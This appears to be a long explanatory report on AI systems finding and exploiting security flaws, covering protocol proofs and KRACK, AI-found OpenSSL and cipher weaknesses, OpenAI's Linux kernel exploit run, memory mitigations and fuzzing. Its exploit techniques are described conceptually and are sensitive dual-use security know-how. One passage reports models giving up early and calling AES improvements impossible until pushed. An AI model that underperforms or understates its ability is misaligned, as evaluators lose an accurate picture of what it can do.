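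Neither tool can succeed on every protocol. In 1999, Nancy Durgin, Patrick Lincoln, John Mitchell and Andre Scedrov proved that secrecy is undecidable when the number of conversations is unlimited. The reason is similar to that behind Rice's theorem. Participants can run a program by performing one step in each conversation and passing the result on in an encrypted message. If they reveal the secret only when the program stops, a perfect secrecy checker could determine whether any program stops.

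Whether an attack exists becomes decidable when the number of conversations is fixed. Michaël Rusinowitch and Mathieu Turuani proved in 2001 that the problem is then NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed attack quickly, but every known method of finding one can take exponentially long in the worst case.

Real attacks are often much simpler than the worst case. Lowe's attack needs only two conversations. He used an automatic checker to search a small version of the repaired protocol, then proved that if the small version was safe, a version of any size was too. Verifying a large protocol still requires a lot of human guidance and can take months, according to *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs*.

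### KRACK and what a proof leaves out

In 2005, researchers at Stanford proved that the four-message exchange at the start of a WPA2 Wi-Fi connection keeps the session key secret and confirms the identity of both sides. Twelve years later, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published KRACK, an attack that lets someone within range decrypt some of the traffic even though the proof is correct.

After receiving the third message, a phone installs the session key and sends the fourth. If the fourth message gets lost, the router resends the third, and the phone installs the same key again, which resets a counter whose values should never repeat. An attacker can cause this reset by blocking the fourth message.

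WPA2 uses the key and the counter to generate a stream of bits, k, and combines it with the data by an operation written ⊕, which gives 0 for two equal bits and 1 for two different ones. After a reset, the phone encrypts two messages, m₁ and m₂, with the same stream. If an eavesdropper combines the two encrypted messages, the stream cancels out:

(m₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ k) = m₁ ⊕ m₂

Suppose m₁ is 1010, m₂ is 0011 and k is 0110. The eavesdropper sees 1100 and 0101, which combine to 1001. An eavesdropper who guesses the first message, perhaps because it is a standard greeting, can combine 1001 with 1010 to recover 0011 without learning the key.

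The proof covered how the two sides agree on a key, but not how often a device installs it. KRACK was therefore a design flaw that the proof could not have revealed, and devices that followed the standard were vulnerable. The Wi-Fi software on some Linux and Android devices made the problem worse by erasing its copy of the key after installing it, so the second installation used an all-zero key.

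In 2020, Cas Cremers, Benjamin Kiesl and Niklas Medinger built a Tamarin model of WPA2 that included the counter and repeated key installation, and used it to prove that the repaired protocol was secure. Tamarin could therefore analyze the problem once researchers knew to include it in the model.

### Protocol-aware fuzzing

Even a perfect protocol needs code that implements it correctly, and ordinary fuzzers test such code poorly. If a fuzzer changes one byte of an encrypted message, the receiver usually detects the change and rejects the message before running the code worth testing.

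A protocol-aware fuzzer works with whole messages and their order. It may skip a message, repeat one, or decrypt part of a message and re-encrypt it under a different key. In 2015, Joeri de Ruiter and Erik Poll used a related method to reconstruct the sequences of messages that TLS libraries accept. They looked for sequences that the protocol does not allow and found new security flaws in GnuTLS, OpenSSL and Java's TLS code. In 2024, Max Ammann, Lucca Hirschi and Steve Kremer built a fuzzer that generates the actions of a Dolev–Yao attacker and tries them on real programs. It found four new vulnerabilities in TLS libraries.

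Language models can help test protocol code because their training data includes the public documents that describe common protocols. ChatAFL, which Ruijie Meng and colleagues presented in 2024, used a model to learn message formats and to suggest a new message when the fuzzer stopped making progress. It found nine previously unknown vulnerabilities, while two earlier protocol fuzzers found three and four. The model could help the fuzzer reach deeper code, but ChatAFL relied on crashes and memory checks to detect flaws, so it would not have detected an attacker impersonating a legitimate user.

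### AI results on cryptographic code

On 27 January 2026, the OpenSSL project fixed 12 vulnerabilities. The security company AISLE (2026) announced that it had found all 12 with an AI system. *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes a company statement that also credits AISLE with 13 of the 14 OpenSSL vulnerabilities that received 2025 catalogue numbers.

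OpenSSL's developers confirmed the flaws when they published and fixed them. Someone outside AISLE also found at least one of them. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credits two AISLE researchers and a person from another organisation with finding a memory error in the code that reads password-protected key files.

The OpenSSL flaws were in the code. *OpenSSL issued security updates to fix 12 flaws, including Remote Code Execution* (Paganini, 2026) describes them as mainly problems with memory safety, parsing and resource handling. Most were the kind of bug that models already find in other software, so they show little about a model's understanding of cryptography.

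Two of the 12 are more informative because they caused no crash, so the finder had to know what the code was supposed to protect to recognise them as bugs. CVE-2025-69418 could leave the last few bytes of a message unencrypted when a program used one encryption mode in a particular way. CVE-2025-15469 made a command-line tool ignore everything after the first 16 megabytes of a file when signing it with certain algorithms.

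Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview also found vulnerabilities in several major cryptographic libraries. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that these were coding errors. crypto.news' *Anthropic limits Claude Mythos rollout as it spots vulnerabilities* instead described them as weaknesses in standards such as TLS, AES-GCM and SSH, which would make them design flaws.

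### AI results on the mathematics of ciphers

The same article, from July 2026, reports that Mythos Preview also found flaws in the algorithms themselves. The most serious was in HAWK, a method for signing digital documents that was a candidate for a US government standard and had already survived two years of expert review. HAWK's designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, which could break most signature methods now in use.

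HAWK's security depends on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain hidden symmetry in the grid would help an attacker, but nobody knew whether an attacker could find it in HAWK. Mythos Preview found it in about 60 hours, at a cost of around $100,000. The researcher supervising it was not an expert on lattices and mostly advised on organising the project.

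The table compares some of the model's attacks with the best earlier ones. Ciphers such as AES scramble data in repeated rounds, and researchers usually study versions with fewer rounds because the full cipher is too strong to break.

| Target | Best earlier attack | Mythos Preview's attack |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, a small version of HAWK | About 2⁶⁴ operations | About 2³⁸ operations |
| AES-128, 7 of 10 rounds | Far too slow to run | 200 to 800 times faster, but still far too slow to run |
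| LEA, 13 of 24 rounds | 2⁸⁶ operations | Less than an hour on a desktop computer |

Breaking HAWK-256 now takes about 67 million times less work than before. Larger versions of HAWK are still impractical to break, but their keys would need to be twice as long to regain their intended strength, which removes much of HAWK's appeal. Birch writes in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (2026) that the designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK from the competition.

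The attacks on HAWK and LEA are easy to verify, because anyone can choose a random key and see whether the attack recovers it. Nobody can run the AES attack, because it would require the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice. The model developed the AES attack in about a week, but two Anthropic researchers needed almost a month to become confident it was correct.

Mythos Preview repeatedly said that improving on known attacks against AES was impossible, and proposed switching to another cipher, until a researcher told it to keep going. Claude Opus 4.7 also gave up early on many ExploitGym tasks, as described above. An evaluator could easily have mistaken either model's low expectations for a limit on its ability.

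*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 191 cryptographic schemes, most of which had lost public competitions. Each task is a game against a program that holds a secret key and answers only certain requests. The model must write an attack that wins, for example by recovering the key, and the benchmark reruns the attack with new random values to rule out luck.

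Of the 49 schemes with known practical attacks, the weakest model broke 32 and the strongest, Claude Mythos 5, broke 42. When models failed, they had usually found the right weakness but ran out of time or money before turning it into working code. Of the 142 schemes with no known practical attack, each model broke between 6 and 12 at full strength.

Some of these attacks were new. Mythos 5 and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5 independently found a way to recover the entire key of SpoC, a method for encrypting data on small devices, after two requests. The flaw was in SpoC's design, and the benchmark's automatic check confirmed the attack. Mythos 5 also found an error in the published security proof of KINDI, a method for exchanging keys. In two other schemes, LIMA and DAGS, the design documents left out details that mattered for security, and the models exploited the resulting weaknesses in the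 code. These two cases fall between design and implementation, because a programmer could follow the specification and still produce an insecure program.

In late November, Anthropic released four papers on the lattice mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards, which should protect data even from quantum computers. Martin reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) that one paper describes a new quantum attack on two of these standards, while the other three support their security. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified the results. An outside panel of cryptographers calculated that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, so it has no practical use at present.

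A more urgent finding became public two days later, when the NSA, the US government's codebreaking agency, and two other US agencies said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the post-quantum standards.

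Neither the agencies nor the companies named the algorithm. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes experts' attempts to identify it. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the NSA's advice that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic-curve cryptography, which uses the geometry of certain curves to create keys and signatures. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) notes that the advice does not describe the algorithms it warns against as broken. On 8 December, *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) relayed a New York Times report whose sources also pointed to elliptic curves. They added that Anthropic had known of the weakness since at least October and that OpenAI had reproduced it in November.

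Web browsers, messaging services and cryptocurrencies all rely on elliptic curves, so no single patch can fix the problem. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they intended.

### Language models and protocol provers

Researchers began pairing language models with protocol provers before these mathematical results. CryptoFormalEval, a 2024 benchmark, tested whether models could find vulnerabilities in protocols with the help of Tamarin. The models received each protocol as a list of messages between named participants, much like the tables above. Real standards are long documents in ordinary English, so this format removed much of the work.

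*MASTA*, from November 2026, starts from an ordinary description of a protocol. One agent turns it into Tamarin rules, and another writes the security properties. A third decides which agent runs next, based on Tamarin's latest result. After every new rule, Tamarin checks that honest participants can still complete the protocol.

Without that check, Tamarin could prove that a protocol is safe only because the protocol does nothing. For example, if a mistake in the rules stops Bob from ever replying, he never reveals a secret, and the proof of safety is valid. Xiao and colleagues also reduce the score of any proof that takes fewer steps than an expert's, because a short proof may result from the same kind of mistake.

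MASTA was tested on 10 protocols and 139 altered versions, some with a vulnerability added. Using Qwen 3.5-plus, which the paper describes as a weaker model, it scored better on average than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 running in their makers' own coding tools. In a smaller test on five protocols, removing MASTA's third agent reduced the scores for security properties and verification to zero. In these tests, how the work was organised therefore mattered more than the choice of model.

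These scores measure how well the system describes known protocols and notices deliberate changes, not how often it would find an unknown flaw in a standard. In other work, *What You Code Is What We Prove* (2025) uses language models to translate the code of Bluetooth apps into formal models, which could reveal where a program departs from a safe design. *CrypFormBench* (2026) tests models on the formal analysis of cryptographic schemes. *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* trains an agent to guide Tamarin through long proofs. The agent has to learn by trial and error on each protocol because far fewer protocol proofs exist than proofs in ordinary mathematics.

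### A ceiling, or a lack of tests?

None of the AI results above is a new attack on the message design of a widely used protocol, although models have found hundreds of memory errors and a weakness in mathematics that much of the internet relies on. This difference is the main reason to suspect a limit on models' ability to find flaws in protocol design.

KRACK suggests a possible cause. Finding it required someone to notice that repeated key installation mattered, although a respected proof had left it out. A prover cannot detect that an event is missing from the protocol model, or determine what the protocol should guarantee, such as whether Bob must know that Alice meant to contact him. Choosing what to model and what to guarantee depends on knowing how people build and use real systems. Better mathematical ability would not necessarily help a language model make these choices, and if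 it chooses wrongly, it may get a valid proof of the wrong claim and so have no error message to learn from.

There is also a good case that models lack only a way to test for protocol flaws. Lowe's attack follows from a few rules, and checkers in the 1990s could find it. HAWK's hidden symmetry was much harder to find and also caused no crash, but Mythos Preview found it when it had a reliable way to check its work. The models in *CryptanalysisBench* likewise found new flaws in published designs once they could play against an automatic opponent. Secrecy is undecidable, but this doesn't distinguish protocol flaws from memory errors, since no algorithm can find every memory error either.

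The lack of new attacks is also weak evidence because researchers have already examined the best-known protocols closely, and some, such as TLS 1.3, may have few design flaws left to find. Nobody has published scores for increasingly capable models on unknown protocol flaws, so nobody can say that the scores have levelled off.

The second explanation is more convincing for flaws like Lowe's, where the attack uses only the messages in the protocol and a prover can confirm it. For flaws like KRACK, a real limit remains plausible, because the searcher has to question the formal model of the protocol as well as search it. A useful benchmark would contain flaws of both kinds that became public after the AI models' training data ended. The AI models would receive the original standard without a hint and have to produce an attack that works on software that follows it.

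## Mitigations, sandboxes and hardened targets

To exploit a memory error in well-defended software, an attacker must also get past the defences around it. Many of these defences are mitigations, which leave the bug in place but make it harder to exploit, for example by hiding the addresses an attacker needs. Others, such as memory-safe languages, prevent a whole class of bug. AI agents have become good at getting around standard mitigations. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents exploited 948 bugs in the Linux kernel with its usual mitigations on, at an average cost of about $1,280 each. Only 21 of their exploits gave full control in a stricter set-up that Google uses for its kernelCTF contest.

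### Hiding addresses

Most exploits depend on knowing where some piece of code or data is in memory. Address randomisation loads a program, or the kernel, in a different place each time it starts. With b random bits, there are 2ᵇ possible places. If the layout stays the same between attempts, an attacker who tries the places one by one needs at most 2ᵇ guesses, and about half that many on average.

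| Typical case | Random bits | Possible places | Average guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel on a PC | 9 | 512 | About 256 |
| Program on an old 32-bit system | 16 | 65,536 | About 33,000 |
| Library in a 64-bit Linux program | 28 | 268 million | About 134 million |

Sixteen bits of randomness in a program's memory layout are too few to stop an attacker from guessing it. In 2004, Hovav Shacham and colleagues took over a web server protected this way in 216 seconds on average. Each wrong guess crashed one of the server's processes, and the server replaced it with another that had the same layout. Using a new layout after every crash would only have doubled the average number of guesses.

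The Linux kernel has even fewer possible positions, but a wrong guess usually crashes the whole machine, so attackers look for a bug that leaks an address instead. The kernel's main code moves as one block, so the distances inside it stay the same. Suppose a function is always 5,000 bytes from the start of the block, and a bug reveals that it is now at address 905,000. The block must start at 900,000, and the attacker can work out the address of everything else in it, so one leaked address replaces up to 2ᵇ guesses.

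Some exploits work without guessing or leaking the kernel's layout. *Big Fish* (Griffiths, 2026) describes how researchers at Calif gained full control of OpenBSD, which rearranges its kernel every time the machine starts. They combined a race condition, caused by a 37-year-old mistake in a counter, with a separate out-of-bounds write. The exploit changed data that they could reach without knowing the layout, then used a pointer in a predictable place. OpenBSD's developers have since patched both bugs.

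### Restricting where the program can go next

Modern processors don't execute memory that holds data, so an attacker usually has to reuse code already in the program. Control-flow integrity makes this harder by checking where the program is about to jump. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and calls one of them through a pointer. If only 40 functions accept the kind of data this call sends, a strict check allows those 40 and stops the program if the pointer leads anywhere else. A shadow stack similarly protects function returns. It keeps a second copy of each return address in protected memory, and the processor stops the program if the two copies differ.

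Neither defence checks ordinary data. In the photo-sharing program from the section on memory errors, an overlong caption changed a user's role from "guest" to "admin". Control-flow integrity would not have stopped this "data-only attack", because the program still ran its normal code in the normal order.

A language model can also write an exploit that uses only the permitted jumps. In his hardest test on the QuickJS engine, Heelan turned on strict control-flow integrity, a shadow stack and a filter that stopped the engine from starting other programs. He also removed the engine's built-in file functions. GPT-5.2's task was to write a file, which it did after just over three hours by combining seven calls to existing functions. That run cost about $50, or $150 counting the other agents working in parallel, so the three defences together added very little to an attacker's costs on this small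 target.

### Sandboxes and chains of exploits

Because a web page may take over the process that displays it, a browser runs that process in a sandbox. The process can open files or start programs only through a more trusted part of the browser. An attacker who controls the process therefore needs a second vulnerability to escape the sandbox, either in the trusted part of the browser or in the operating system. Chrome also has the inner sandbox around V8's memory, which stopped every public model in ExploitBench's main test from running code of its choice.

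The attack fails if any exploit in the chain fails. If four exploits each work 90% of the time, independently, the chain works 66% of the time (0.9⁴). If each works half the time, the chain works only 6% of the time. Unreliable exploits that might be useful individually are therefore much less useful against a sandbox.

Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview built such a chain, a browser exploit that combined four vulnerabilities to escape both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. The company chose to publish this success and did not say how many attempts failed. Most of the browser results described so far came from tests without the full sandbox, so they measure only how well a model can start a chain.

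Sandboxes also depend on the kernel. Even a tightly restricted process has to make some requests to the operating system, and a bug in the kernel code that handles one of those requests can let the process escape. A sandbox that allows fewer requests exposes fewer kernel bugs.

### Memory tagging

Memory tagging makes the processor check whether a pointer still matches the memory it points to. In the version in some Arm chips, each 16-byte block of memory has a 4-bit tag, a number from 0 to 15. A pointer to that block holds the same number in bits that the address does not need. If the two numbers differ when the program uses the pointer, the processor can stop the program.

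In the caption example, suppose the editor's pointer and the caption's slot both have tag 7. When the program frees the slot, the allocator gives it a new tag, say 12. The editor's pointer still has tag 7, so the next attempt to save the caption fails. If the allocator picks the new tag at random from all 16 possible tags, then one time in 16 it will pick 7 again and the faulty write will go through. An exploit that needs two independent matches succeeds one time in 256, and one that needs three succeeds one time in 4,096.

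At these odds, an attacker who tries a one-match exploit on 100 phones will gain control of about six and crash something on the other 94, and the crash reports may reveal the bug. An allocator can also give neighbouring slots different tags, so that a write running from one slot into the next always fails. Unlike control-flow integrity, tagging stops the faulty access itself, so it can protect data such as a user's role as well as jump targets.

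Tagging still has gaps. All 16 bytes of a block have the same tag, so tagging misses an overflow that goes a few bytes past a 10-byte array but stays in the block. It also misses an overflow from one field of an object to another. Tags can also leak, as addresses can. In *TikTag* (2024), Juhee Kim and colleagues learned tags on Google's Pixel 8 phone by observing work that the processor does in advance and may discard. They succeeded more than 95% of the time, in under four seconds. Apple's iPhone 17, from September 2025, has a stricter form of tagging that is partly meant to prevent such leaks.

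### OpenAI's Linux run

In mid-October 2026, OpenAI ran the largest published test of AI agents against standard mitigations. It searched the Linux kernel for local privilege escalations, which let someone with an ordinary account take full control of the machine. The tests ran on virtual machines with a standard Linux distribution and its protections enabled, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026).

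Leong's *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (2026) describes how the agents divided the work. Scouts picked out security-relevant code that an ordinary user could reach. Analysts read that code and reported anything suspicious. Other agents tried to trigger each suspected bug on a virtual machine and kept the evidence if they succeeded. Exploit agents then tried to turn the confirmed bugs into working attacks, and a final group drafted patches. The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) adds that human researchers review the exploit, the patch and the proposed severity before a report goes to the maintainers.

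The table shows how each stage narrowed the search. The scouting figures come from the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI обнаружили 948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux* (2026), and the others are OpenAI's.

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Scouting | 5,034 areas of code with about 2.8 million lines, or 7% of the kernel |
| Analysis | 2,308 suspected bugs |
| Validation | 1,724 bugs reproduced |
| Exploitation | 948 bugs exploited for full control, and 291 for leaking information |
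| Patching | Draft patches for the 948 |

Another agent could reproduce about three quarters of the bugs the analysts suspected. When Heelan tested o3 on one part of the kernel in 2025, o3 produced false reports several times as often as it found the known bug. Agents that can run the code largely avoid false reports, at least for bugs that leave visible evidence.

The headline figure of 30 hours is, according to The Hacker News, the time the agents took to reproduce the 1,724 bugs. Radar Digital reports that the whole run and the analysis that followed took ten days. The work cost $1,213,430 at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

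OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026) lists four of the defences that were on: randomisation of the kernel's address, two processor features that stop the kernel from running, or accidentally reading or changing, an ordinary program's memory, and a check on the size of data that the kernel copies to and from programs. These defences are common on ordinary Linux machines, so the 948 exploits are better evidence of danger to real users than exploits tested with the defences off. The run provides no evidence on how well memory tagging works, because tagging was not among the four and the two processor features belong to Intel and AMD chips.

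### New techniques

OpenAI's researchers found at least ten exploitation techniques that they believe are new. Radar Digital reports that the researchers examined only a sample of the exploits, so there may be more new techniques, and that the outside experts they consulted did not know the ten techniques. OpenAI has kept the details secret.

The Hacker News lists the ten new techniques by type. Two fill a chosen part of the heap with kinds of kernel object not previously known to have been used for this. Two arrange whole pages of memory to make an exploit more reliable, and one involves a type confusion. The other five are data-only attacks, which don't redirect the processor. This is a warning for defenders who rely on control-flow integrity, because the agents had several ways to gain full control without breaking its rules.

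The techniques also help show how much models rely on memorisation. Earlier tests found that models recall general methods for a type of bug, so they might fail where no published method works. These agents went beyond published methods by finding new techniques for rearranging memory. But those techniques are still variations on a well-studied problem, so they are weaker evidence that a model could invent an attack on an unfamiliar defence.

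### The bugs without an exploit

The agents reproduced 1,724 bugs and exploited 948 of them to gain full control. We cannot infer from the remaining 776 how many bugs the mitigations stopped.

The agents used 291 bugs to leak information, so only 485 may have had no exploit at all. Leaks are valuable in themselves, and an attacker could combine one with a second bug that is useless alone.

Some of the remaining 485 may be duplicates. The agents wrote 1,169 exploits for full control, which OpenAI reduced to 948 distinct bugs after comparing variants and the fixes they needed, according to Radar Digital. If the 1,724 count dates from before this comparison, and each exploit started from a different reproduced bug, then only 555 reports lacked an exploit for full control, or 264 after subtracting the 291 leaks.

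Other bugs may only crash the machine, like the 27-year-old OpenBSD bug described earlier. However much AI models improve, some of these bugs would still not let an attacker take over the machine.

But some of the unexploited bugs probably need only a better model or more time. In July, the same research harness produced exploits for 166 bugs with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Bot Mutiny. In October, the newer model exploited 5.7 times as many, even though the kernel had received three more months of fixes. The increase could come from finding more bugs, exploiting a larger share of them, or both. In June, before it built this pipeline, OpenAI reported 24 exploits by GPT-5.5-Cyber. The three totals come from different budgets and methods, but they show no sign of leveling off.

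A fair test would give the bugs that the agents failed to exploit in October to human experts and later models. If any of them exploited a bug, the October failure on that bug was due to the agents. A bug that none of them could exploit might still be exploitable, but there would be much stronger evidence that the limit was in the bug itself.

### What exploit costs say about defences

Mitigations make attacks more expensive, so the price of an exploit roughly measures how much protection they provide. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol's 166 exploits cost $513,690, or about $3,090 each. By October, the average had fallen by almost 60%, to about $1,280 for each bug exploited for full control. The October figure includes finding the bug, failed attempts and patches, but not the human reviewers' time.

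These averages don't show how much each defence contributed. Measuring that would require running the same agents on the same bugs with and without each defence. If a defence raised the average price from $1,000 to $1,280, it would have added $280 for the bugs the agents could still exploit. It might also have stopped them from exploiting other bugs at all, so a low average price does not make a defence worthless. In ExploitGym's repeat tests, Mythos Preview repeated fewer than a third of its successes with the defences on, which gives some idea of this second effect.

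OpenNET compares the $1,280 with the $20,000 to $70,000 prizes that the hacking contests Pwn2Own and TyphoonPWN pay for an exploit of this kind. Those prizes depend partly on each contest's choice of targets and rules, and partly on how rare good exploits are, which changes when one run can produce hundreds. The comparison therefore suggests that expert skill is becoming cheaper, but it does not measure the drop in the cost of writing an exploit.

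Google's kernelCTF set-up was much more resistant. It limits the code that an attacker can reach (the attack surface), for example by turning off optional features. OpenNET reports that 21 of OpenAI's exploits for full control and 25 of its leaks worked there. OpenNET names older models than the ones OpenAI used, so its details may be unreliable, but these two figures are the best available measure of the gap between ordinary and hardened Linux.

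The 21 successes are about 2% of 948. If someone had paid for the entire run only to get those 21, each would have cost about $57,800, which is 45 times the average and within the range of the contest prizes. A search aimed at the hardened set-up from the start would probably have cost less, since the agents would not have spent money on code that is unreachable in that set-up. They might also have adapted more of their existing exploits.

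Turning off unused features therefore seems to have protected Linux far better than the standard mitigations did. An attacker cannot use a bug in code they cannot reach, even if the exploit costs nothing to develop. But 21 exploits from a single run is still a large number by human standards. All kernelCTF entrants combined had demonstrated 26 exploits for full control in 2026 by early November.

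### FrontierCyber and fully hardened targets

Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on a wider range of systems with its FrontierCyber suite, which uses current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* explains that the model receives a goal it can prove it has reached, but nobody plants a bug or prepares a route. Some challenges require finding a new vulnerability, and others require exploiting a known one in a realistic configuration.

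Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular sorted the challenges in advance by how hard it expected them to be.

| Expected difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so human expectations of difficulty were a poor predictor of the models' results. But neither model solved any Elite challenges. Irregular concludes that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

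In two of the published cases, Astra found a memory error and used it to run its own code. The first was in a widely used database system, where the code ran with all the rights of the database server. An attacker would have needed only network access to the server. The second was in the JavaScript engine of a common browser, but Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox. With the sandbox on, an attacker would have needed another exploit to escape it.

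In a third case, Astra found that an app on an up-to-date mobile device could change or delete text messages even though it had permission only to read them. The fault was in how the system enforced its permissions. Mitigations for memory errors, such as memory tagging and control-flow integrity, could not have detected it because every memory access and jump was legitimate.

Two zeros in a row on the Elite challenges are not enough to show a lasting limit on what models can do. When a test records only complete success, a model one step away from it scores the same as a model that has made no progress. GPT-5.5 gained code execution on none of ExploitBench's V8 bugs in the main test in May, and Astra did so on all of them in September. The same could happen with the Elite challenges, or some defences might hold for much longer. The Linux results do not settle this either, because they involve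 an attacker who already has an account on the machine, which is a much better starting position than having to break in from outside.

Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI has since rated GPT-6 Cyber's abilities as Critical on its own scale, up from High for GPT-5.6 Cyber. In the April 2025 version of that scale, one way for a model to reach Critical was to develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. The rating suggests that OpenAI no longer relies on hardened targets being out of reach. But the rating is a company's judgement about risk, and repeating FrontierCyber with GPT-6 Cyber would provide better evidence.

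### Removing a class of bug

Memory-safe languages prevent most memory errors. They check each array access against the array's length, unless the compiler can tell that the access is safe. To prevent use-after-free bugs, languages such as Java and Python keep an object in memory for as long as any part of the program can reach it. The compiler for Rust, a newer language used in operating systems, checks the source code instead. It would reject the photo-sharing program if the editor could still hold a pointer to a caption after another part of the program had freed it. A mistake may still stop the program, but it does not give an attacker a stray write.

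In *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024), Jeff Vander Stoep and Alex Rebert reported that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, as programmers wrote more of their new code in memory-safe languages. A year later, Vander Stoep wrote that about five million lines of Rust in Android had produced one potential memory-safety vulnerability, which Google fixed before release. He put the historical rate for C and C++ at around 1,000 per million lines. People have had less time to find bugs in the newer Rust code, but that could hardly explain a difference of several thousandfold.

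Google achieved this without rewriting most of its old code. Vander Stoep and Rebert argued that old code becomes safer with age, as people find and fix its bugs, so new code deserves the most attention. AI models weaken this argument. One found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, and a cheap search can now cover old code that no expert would have had time to reread.

Memory-safe languages also allow exceptions. Rust lets programmers mark a section of code as unsafe and take responsibility for making its memory accesses safe, which is sometimes necessary to control hardware or call a library written in C. The virtual machine monitor in which Mythos Preview found an out-of-bounds write contained unsafe code. Rust also doesn't prevent missing password checks or flawed cryptographic protocols. It prevents data races in safe code, but two cash machines that each lock an account correctly could still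 both approve a withdrawal of the same money, as in the section on race conditions.

### What a proof covers

Formal verification can rule out a much wider range of mistakes. Someone states in mathematical terms what a program must always or never do, and then proves it from the code. For an array of length n, the statement might be that every position i the program uses satisfies

0 ≤ i < n

A tester cannot try every input, since even a 16-byte input has 2¹²⁸ possible values, but a proof covers them all. Rice's theorem does not rule out such a proof, because the proof only has to work for one program.

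Such proofs have taken too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. Language models could reduce that work by writing the proofs. A proof checker is an unusually good oracle because it checks every step and rejects any proof with a gap, so nobody has to trust the model's reasoning.

A proof checker cannot establish whether the statement being proved is the right one. Suppose someone proves that a single-threaded test program built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This would be a much stronger guarantee than fuzzing could give, but an attacker could still look for bugs it doesn't cover. An error might occur when the input is longer, when two threads use the library at the same time, or when an application calls the library in a way the test program never does.

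Other bugs involve no memory error. The OpenSSL tool described earlier, which signed only the first 16 megabytes of a file, could pass a proof of memory safety for inputs of any length. To rule out that bug, someone would have to specify that the signature must cover the whole file and prove that the tool meets that requirement.

Other code can also corrupt the data of a verified library that shares its memory. If an application written in C loads the library, a stray write elsewhere in the application can change the library's data. The proof is still correct, but it assumes that nothing else interferes with the library's memory, and that is no longer true. Faults in the compiler or the processor can also break the proof's assumptions, unless the proof covers those as well.

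## What fuzzing reaches and what it misses

Few programs come with any mathematical proof, so most developers rely on testing, and fuzzing is one of its most productive forms. By 2020, Google's fuzzers were running on more than 25,000 machines and had found about 16,000 bugs in Chrome and 11,000 in over 160 open-source projects. Random changes to an input could trigger these bugs. The bugs that remain tend to need a rare value, an unusual set-up or unlucky timing, and language models have found many of them in code that fuzzers had tested for years.

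### The fuzzing loop

A coverage-guided fuzzer starts with a few valid inputs, called seeds, such as small image files. It then repeats four steps:

1. Choose an input from the collection.
2. Change it at random, for example by flipping a bit or deleting a few bytes.
3. Run the program on the result and record which branches of the code execute.
4. Report the input if the program crashes. Add it to the collection if it reached a new branch, or ran a known branch many more times than before. Otherwise discard it.

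*Fuzzing* (Böhme and Cadar, 2020) explains that the fuzzer can get gradually deeper into the code because it saves each input that reaches new code. Suppose a program accepts only files that begin with the letters "SCAN". A random guess at all four bytes has about a one in 4.3 billion (256⁴) chance of being right. But if the program checks the letters one at a time, a correct first letter makes it run a new branch. The fuzzer saves that file and now has to guess only the second letter. If it changes only the byte being checked, it needs 256 tries per letter on average, or 1,024 in total.

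The advantage disappears if the program compares all four letters in a single step, because it then runs the same code for an input with three correct letters as for one with none. The odds return to one in 4.3 billion. A seed that already begins with "SCAN" solves the problem, so good seeds can matter more than a fast computer.

### Harnesses and sanitizers

A fuzzer produces bytes, but most code expects more structured input, so someone has to write a harness that turns the bytes into calls to the code under test. For the Linux kernel, people instead write descriptions of the requests that a program can make and what each request must contain. Google's kernel fuzzer, syzkaller, uses these descriptions to generate sequences of requests, and a service called Syzbot runs it continuously. If no harness calls a piece of code, running the fuzzer for longer will not test it.

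*No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* describes a bug that is hard to find by fuzzing in XNU, the kernel of Apple's operating systems. A function that receives several network messages at once was supposed to reuse an old buffer if it was large enough. A comment explained this, but the comparison below it was reversed, so the kernel could write past the end of a buffer that was too small. The mistake is obvious when the comment and the code are read together. To find it, a fuzzer would have needed a harness that varied the buffer size while also controlling the messages arriving over the network. The bug first shipped in September 2023, and Apple fixed it in March 2026. The researchers found it by asking an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 to look for particular types of bug in particular parts of the kernel.

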